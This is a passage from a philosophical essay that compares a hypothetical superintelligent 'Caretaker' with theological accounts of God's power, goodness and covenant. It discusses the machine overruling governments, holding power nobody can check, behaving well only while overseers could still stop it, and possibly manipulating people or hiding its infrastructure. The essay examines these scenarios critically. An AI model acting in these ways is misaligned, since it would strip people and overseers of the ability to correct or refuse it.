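Aquinas distinguished between protecting a child from a fire and giving her existence. What the Caretaker does is more like protecting her from the fire. It keeps hunger and disease away, and without it people would go on existing for as long as they could feed themselves.

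Ines used to grow tomatoes for her village. Now the Caretaker delivers better ones free, and nobody needs hers. The Anglican writer cadoyle, in *Anglicanism, The Pope's Encyclical, and Artificial Intelligence*, cites the twentieth-century theologian Austin Farrer's idea of double agency, in which one action is wholly the creature's and wholly God's gift. On that view God is at work in Ines's gardening, whereas the Caretaker does the work in her place. A considerate Caretaker might notice that she misses growing tomatoes and leave the job to her. But it would have to stop supplying them to make room for her, and Tanner's God never has to withdraw for people to act.

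The Caretaker could come closer to God's position if it ran copies of human minds on its own computers. Suppose Ines is dying and agrees to be copied, and the copy really is Ines. She would then depend on the Caretaker at every moment for her existence and her power to think. This would make her position worse, because the Caretaker could pause her or edit her memories, and it might have other uses for the processors she runs on. So someone's power over us is not harmless just because we depend on them for our existence. Aquinas and Tanner also need God to be something other than one more agent in the world, and a machine with processors to share out does not meet that condition.

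Theologians have begun to ask whether machines could take over divine attributes, as Kuznetsov (2026) does in *Divine Omniscience in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. In *The discourse around AI has quasi-religious overtones*, an interview published by LMU Munich, the Protestant theologian Christoph Heilig says that talk of an all-knowing, all-powerful superintelligence does not match the theological idea of God. Non-competition is a good reason to agree with him, because more knowledge or power would not bring a machine any closer to having this attribute.

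The Caretaker partly resembles Kierkegaard's God, who can give without keeping a hold on the recipient. It takes no pride in its generosity and doesn't sulk if Ines forgets to thank it. But it needs land and electricity, so its interests could one day conflict with hers. And unlike with Schleiermacher's God, Ines can act on the Caretaker in return, even if only by sending back the tomatoes.

### Goodness that comes from training

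Most classical theists think God could not have been anything but good, whereas the Caretaker's goodness depends on how people trained it, and they might have trained it differently.

In *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?*, an essay for the Hastings Center, the bioethicist Gregory Kaebnick discusses a puzzle from Plato's *Euthyphro*. Are good things good because God chooses them, or does he choose them because they are good? Many believers refuse to pick, since they think God and goodness are inseparable. When Kaebnick replaces God with AI, the question is no longer puzzling. A machine's choice doesn't make something good, and it is easy to imagine a machine choosing something bad. He sees no reason to assume that it would choose the good.

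Kaebnick shows that being a superintelligence does not guarantee goodness, which leaves open whether designers could build goodness in. Luck thought a machine with hardwired goodwill could still be an agent, and he may be right. But the Caretaker's builders could observe it only while they were still able to stop it, and good behavior during that time would not show how it would behave once nobody could.

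A defender of the Caretaker can rightly point out that believers also have only evidence of God's goodness, as Rachels insisted. But believers don't have to decide, based on that evidence, whether God will exist.

Even a Caretaker with excellent values has to decide what counts as an atrocity. Everyone agrees that massacres do, but suppose it concludes that slaughterhouses do too, and closes them all overnight. It may be right, and later generations may be grateful. But people would discover that "only to prevent atrocities" had always meant "only to prevent what the Caretaker considers atrocities". A God who is perfectly good and knows everything would at least never be mistaken about what counts as one.

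### Freedom from other masters

Believers who use the exclusivity argument say that a person who belongs to God belongs to nobody else. The Caretaker could offer a practical version of this freedom. A woman who stays with a violent husband because he pays the rent could leave him, and a farm worker could walk away from a boss who insults him, because both would still eat. David Walker had to persuade his readers that God had never licensed the slaveholders, but the Caretaker could disarm the slave patrol. People might then look one another in the eye more easily than they ever have. Sparrow's comparison with pets leaves out this large benefit.

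But Walker's argument depends on a master who shares his authority with no one, whereas the Caretaker's founders chose its values. If they included their own prejudices, they would go on ruling through it after they died. Thomas Bacon told slaves that their masters were God's overseers, and anyone who could claim to speak for the Caretaker, or to have shaped it, might acquire a similar authority. Another country might also build its own Caretaker. Ines's village could then be at the mercy of two machines with conflicting plans for it, a danger that people who believe in one God don't have to worry about.

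A believer may also object that she already has a master. She does not have to regard the Caretaker as another one, since it claims no right to her obedience and asks for no worship. She could treat its power like that of the sea, as something she has to live with but doesn't serve, although the Caretaker, unlike the sea, has plans for her.

### Promises and complaints

The Caretaker does best on the covenant. Job had to wait for God's answer, which was mostly questions. The Caretaker can listen to every complaint on the day someone makes it, explain its reasons in the complainant's own language and often change its plans. People could even settle the covenant's terms before the Caretaker had any power, so they would not have to agree under threat, as Israel did in Rav Avdimi's account of God holding the mountain over them.

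Some religious writers would deny that a machine can be a party to a covenant. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who advises the Vatican on AI, argues in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence* that only human beings are moral and legal agents, and that AI systems must remain legal objects however complex they are. If he is right, the Caretaker's "promise" to Ines is only a forecast of what it will do, or perhaps a commitment by its makers, and the machine does not wrong her by breaking it. Peter Kirchschlaeger, a theologian quoted in the University of Lucerne's *Belief in the Sacred Super AI* (2026), criticises belief in an all-knowing superintelligence as a "techno-religion" that offers no personal relationship with the divine. He is discussing religion rather than promises, but the rabbis' God was also someone people could have a relationship with.

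A superintelligence that plans and keeps track of its commitments might be able to promise after all. If it can, and its designers have also found a way to make it unable to break its word, they could have it promise never to do certain things to Ines without her agreement. She would then have a veto, the kind of power Alimi thinks a classical theist would have to find for people. A God who binds himself by a promise could give her the same protection.

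The generals who planned the massacres would want a veto too, and the Caretaker could not have stopped them if they had one. Its designers could instead let a jury of citizens, drawn by lot, approve or refuse each intervention. This might work well, as long as the jury did not side with the generals. But wherever the jury's decision is final, people are no longer at the Caretaker's mercy, so the example of God is needed only to justify dependence on power that nobody can check.

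### A ruler in plain view

Kant feared that if God's majesty were visible, people would behave well out of fear. The Caretaker is visible, but it punishes nobody and ignores lies, adultery and meanness, so Ines still has to be honest by her own efforts. It does prevent massacres, which takes away the generals' chance to refrain from them for the right reasons, but few people would complain about that. Kant's worry therefore applies less to the Caretaker than to a visible God who threatened sinners with hell.

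A superintelligence could compel people more gently. *Antiqua et nova* (2025), the Vatican's note on artificial intelligence, warns that AI may prove more seductive than the idols of the Bible, which "have mouths but do not speak", because AI can speak, or seem to. *We Must Steward, Not Subjugate Nor Worship AI*, an essay in the journal The New Atlantis, describes an Italian programmer who cooks dinner with a chatbot companion and praises its unwavering loyalty. It also reports that people in the technology industry discuss "cognitive security", the ability to avoid intellectual and emotional manipulation.

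The Caretaker would be much more persuasive than a chatbot. When it asks Ines whether she wants a new road, it knows which wording would get a yes. If it uses that knowledge, its consultations are worthless, and if it doesn't, it is holding back by choice. Pettit counts misrepresentation as interference, but choosing among true ways of wording a question is harder to classify, and every question has to be worded somehow.

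The Caretaker could also hide, as Hick's God does, and let people think that the harvests were simply good, but it would then have to stop consulting them. Its hiding would also be a deception, because it would have to conceal power stations and factories that people could otherwise have found, whereas Hick's God leaves people in a world that they can reasonably interpret in more than one way.

### Who made whom

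Believers base several claims on God's having made people. Walker thought it made God their owner, and Hadsell thinks it makes him a parent with the right to command. The Caretaker has made nobody, though it might one day design embryos and bring up the children. But if Swan is right that parents lose their authority over grown children, and Nozick is right that people have claims even against their makers, the Caretaker would have little right to rule those children as adults. So it doesn't lose much by not having made people.

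Unlike God, a superintelligence would be made by people. Vodičar (2025), in *Is Artificial Intelligence God-Given or On Its Way to Becoming God*, writes that man has created artificial intelligence just as God created man, and that it is increasingly taking over the role of an irreplaceable partner and even of God. Religious writers call this idolatry, which means giving something created the place that belongs to God. The Vatican document *Antiqua et nova* quotes the Book of Wisdom, an ancient Jewish text in the Catholic Bible, on the man who makes an idol: "he is better than the objects he worships since he has life". It adds that people who look to AI as something greater than themselves are really worshipping humanity, which becomes "enslaved to its own work".

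Pope Leo XIV took up the theme in his 2026 encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, on protecting the human person in the age of AI. By Kaebnick's account, the pope thinks that AI is not "inherently evil" but cannot be morally neutral either, and that seeing it as replacing God is a form of idolatry. He asks for regulation, including open intellectual property structures that would keep AI's power from concentrating among a few very rich people. Kaebnick contrasts the pope's view with the reaction at AGI House, a shared home for software developers in Silicon Valley. One of its founders told a *New York Times* reporter that AI "displaces God" and will achieve what many religions claim their deities could.

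The warning in the Book of Wisdom holds for statues. A sculptor is better than his statue because he is alive, and the statue cannot hurt him. The Caretaker, however, has disabled two armies. Even if it has no inner life, and Benanti is right that no algorithm can have the breath of life, it has people in its power. Having made it does not protect them from it, just as having raised a son does not protect a frail father from him.

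Idolatry and domination are also different problems. Ines can eat the Caretaker's food and think no more of the Caretaker than she does of the water company. She doesn't worship it, but she is still at its mercy. Someone else might worship a chatbot that has no power over him.

The religious writers are more helpful on dignity as worth. If people have worth because they can reason, a machine that reasons better might seem to have more of it. The theologian Ted Peters asks in *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Hava Tirosh-Samuelson* whether humans might have to surrender their claim to dignity to a superior intelligence. cadoyle thinks Leo's encyclical depends on an older theology that ranks creatures by their capacities, and that anyone who defends human dignity this way will have to retreat each year as machines improve. cadoyle instead sees dignity as "answerability, not autonomy", which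 people have because God speaks to them and they can reply, so they would keep it however capable machines became.

A person who doesn't believe in God can reach a similar result more simply, from the Kantian idea that dignity is an "unconditioned, incomparable worth", which Peters (2025) quotes in *Machine Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence, Super-Intelligence, and Human Dignity*. If dignity cannot be compared, the Caretaker can't have more of it than Ines, just as a brilliant mathematician doesn't have more than a slow pupil. Peters mainly asks whether machines could have dignity, and worries that restrictions meant to keep people safe might prevent anyone from finding out. The Caretaker might turn out to have dignity without Ines losing any.

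### The choice not to build

Alimi's God could avoid dominating human beings only by not creating them, but the people who built the Caretaker could have gone on living without it. So Ines has lost a kind of life she could have had, and she can complain to the people who decided to build the Caretaker, whereas no creature can make such a complaint about God. This makes her more like the foundling in Alimi's example, who could have been free in a better society.

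Benanti thinks nobody should make this decision without broad scientific agreement that the machine will be safe and controllable, and "clear public consent". He calls building uncontrollable systems morally unacceptable, so the Caretaker would fail his first condition even if the public consented. Suppose eighty per cent of the world voted for it, but Ines voted against it and her granddaughter was born ten years later. Ordinary constitutions also bind people who voted against them or were not yet born, but those people can campaign to change them. No later vote could free Ines or her granddaughter from the Caretaker's power.

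If no one had built the Caretaker, the minorities it saved would be dead, along with a great many people who would have starved or died of curable diseases. A survivor could tell Ines that he would have died if she had been free of the Caretaker, and it is hard to think of a good answer. This might justify the decision to build it, but it would not show that life under the Caretaker leaves people's standing intact, since people can have good reason to accept a loss.

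Some of AGI House's residents might reply that nobody has a choice, because AI is coming anyway. Kaebnick distinguishes the belief that nobody can stop AI, which is compatible with trying to escape it, from the belief that whatever happens will be wonderful, which assumes that whatever AI chooses is good. He thinks people should regulate AI even if it were God, because the good is worth pursuing either way. That is fair as a moral claim, but once the Caretaker exists, people can regulate it only if it lets them.

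The same limit applies to the stewardship that the *New Atlantis* essay recommends as a middle course between subjugating AI and worshipping it. The essay compares AI with the wolf, which early humans slowly learned to train and live with. This is sensible advice about tools that people can control, but under the Caretaker people would be in the wolf's position.

### Carers who are not gods

People also depend on one another. In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre complains that moral philosophers have mostly written as if everyone were a healthy adult. Everybody starts as a helpless infant, most people are ill or frail at some time, and some need care all their lives. Aristotle admired a "great-souled" man who is ashamed to receive benefits and prefers to forget them. MacIntyre thinks this man is deluded about himself. He argues that people need "virtues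 of acknowledged dependence", such as receiving help gratefully. Even independence requires help, because a child learns to think for herself only if others feed, protect and teach her.

If MacIntyre is right, nobody can object to the Caretaker just because it feeds and heals people. Suppose Ines has a stroke, and her son washes her and cuts up her food. She depends on him, but few people would call her degraded. Her son is finite, does not give her existence, and can do wrong, so he resembles the Caretaker more than God does. Human care therefore looks like a better precedent than dependence on God, and an atheist can accept it without imagining a perfect being.

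The comparison with parents also has limits. MacIntyre says that good parents teach a child to do what is good whether or not it pleases them, so she eventually becomes able to judge for herself and to disagree with them. The Caretaker could encourage this, but the villagers could never leave home as grown children do. A defender might rightly answer that some disabled people never become independent either, and that MacIntyre insists caring for them is no less honourable. So the prospect of independence can't be the only thing that makes care harmless.

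MacIntyre also describes care as a network of giving and receiving. Ines once fed her son, and somebody will probably feed him one day. People often cannot repay those who looked after them, so they look after someone else. The carer knows that he could have been the patient. The Caretaker was never a child, will never have a stroke and doesn't need Ines. If it also nurses everyone better than their relatives could, her son will never learn to nurse anyone, and people will depend on the machine instead of on each other. It could supply the medicine and leave the nursing to him, though he would do it less well.

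The son is also answerable to other people. If he neglects his mother, a neighbour can ring the doctor, and the doctor can ring the police. MacIntyre recognises that networks of care are also structures of unequal power, which people can use to dominate and deprive others. If the son locked the door and let nobody in, his kindness would no longer be enough to reassure anyone, and the Caretaker is always in that position.

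Finally, the son may decide what his mother has for lunch while she can't speak, but caring for her gives him no authority over the village. The Caretaker therefore needs another reason to overrule a government, and protecting others can be one. A passer-by who sees a man about to shoot someone may knock the gun out of his hand, although she has never looked after him and he doesn't consent. The Caretaker was right to stop the generals for the same reason. But the passer-by then goes home, while the Caretaker keeps its power over the whole village.
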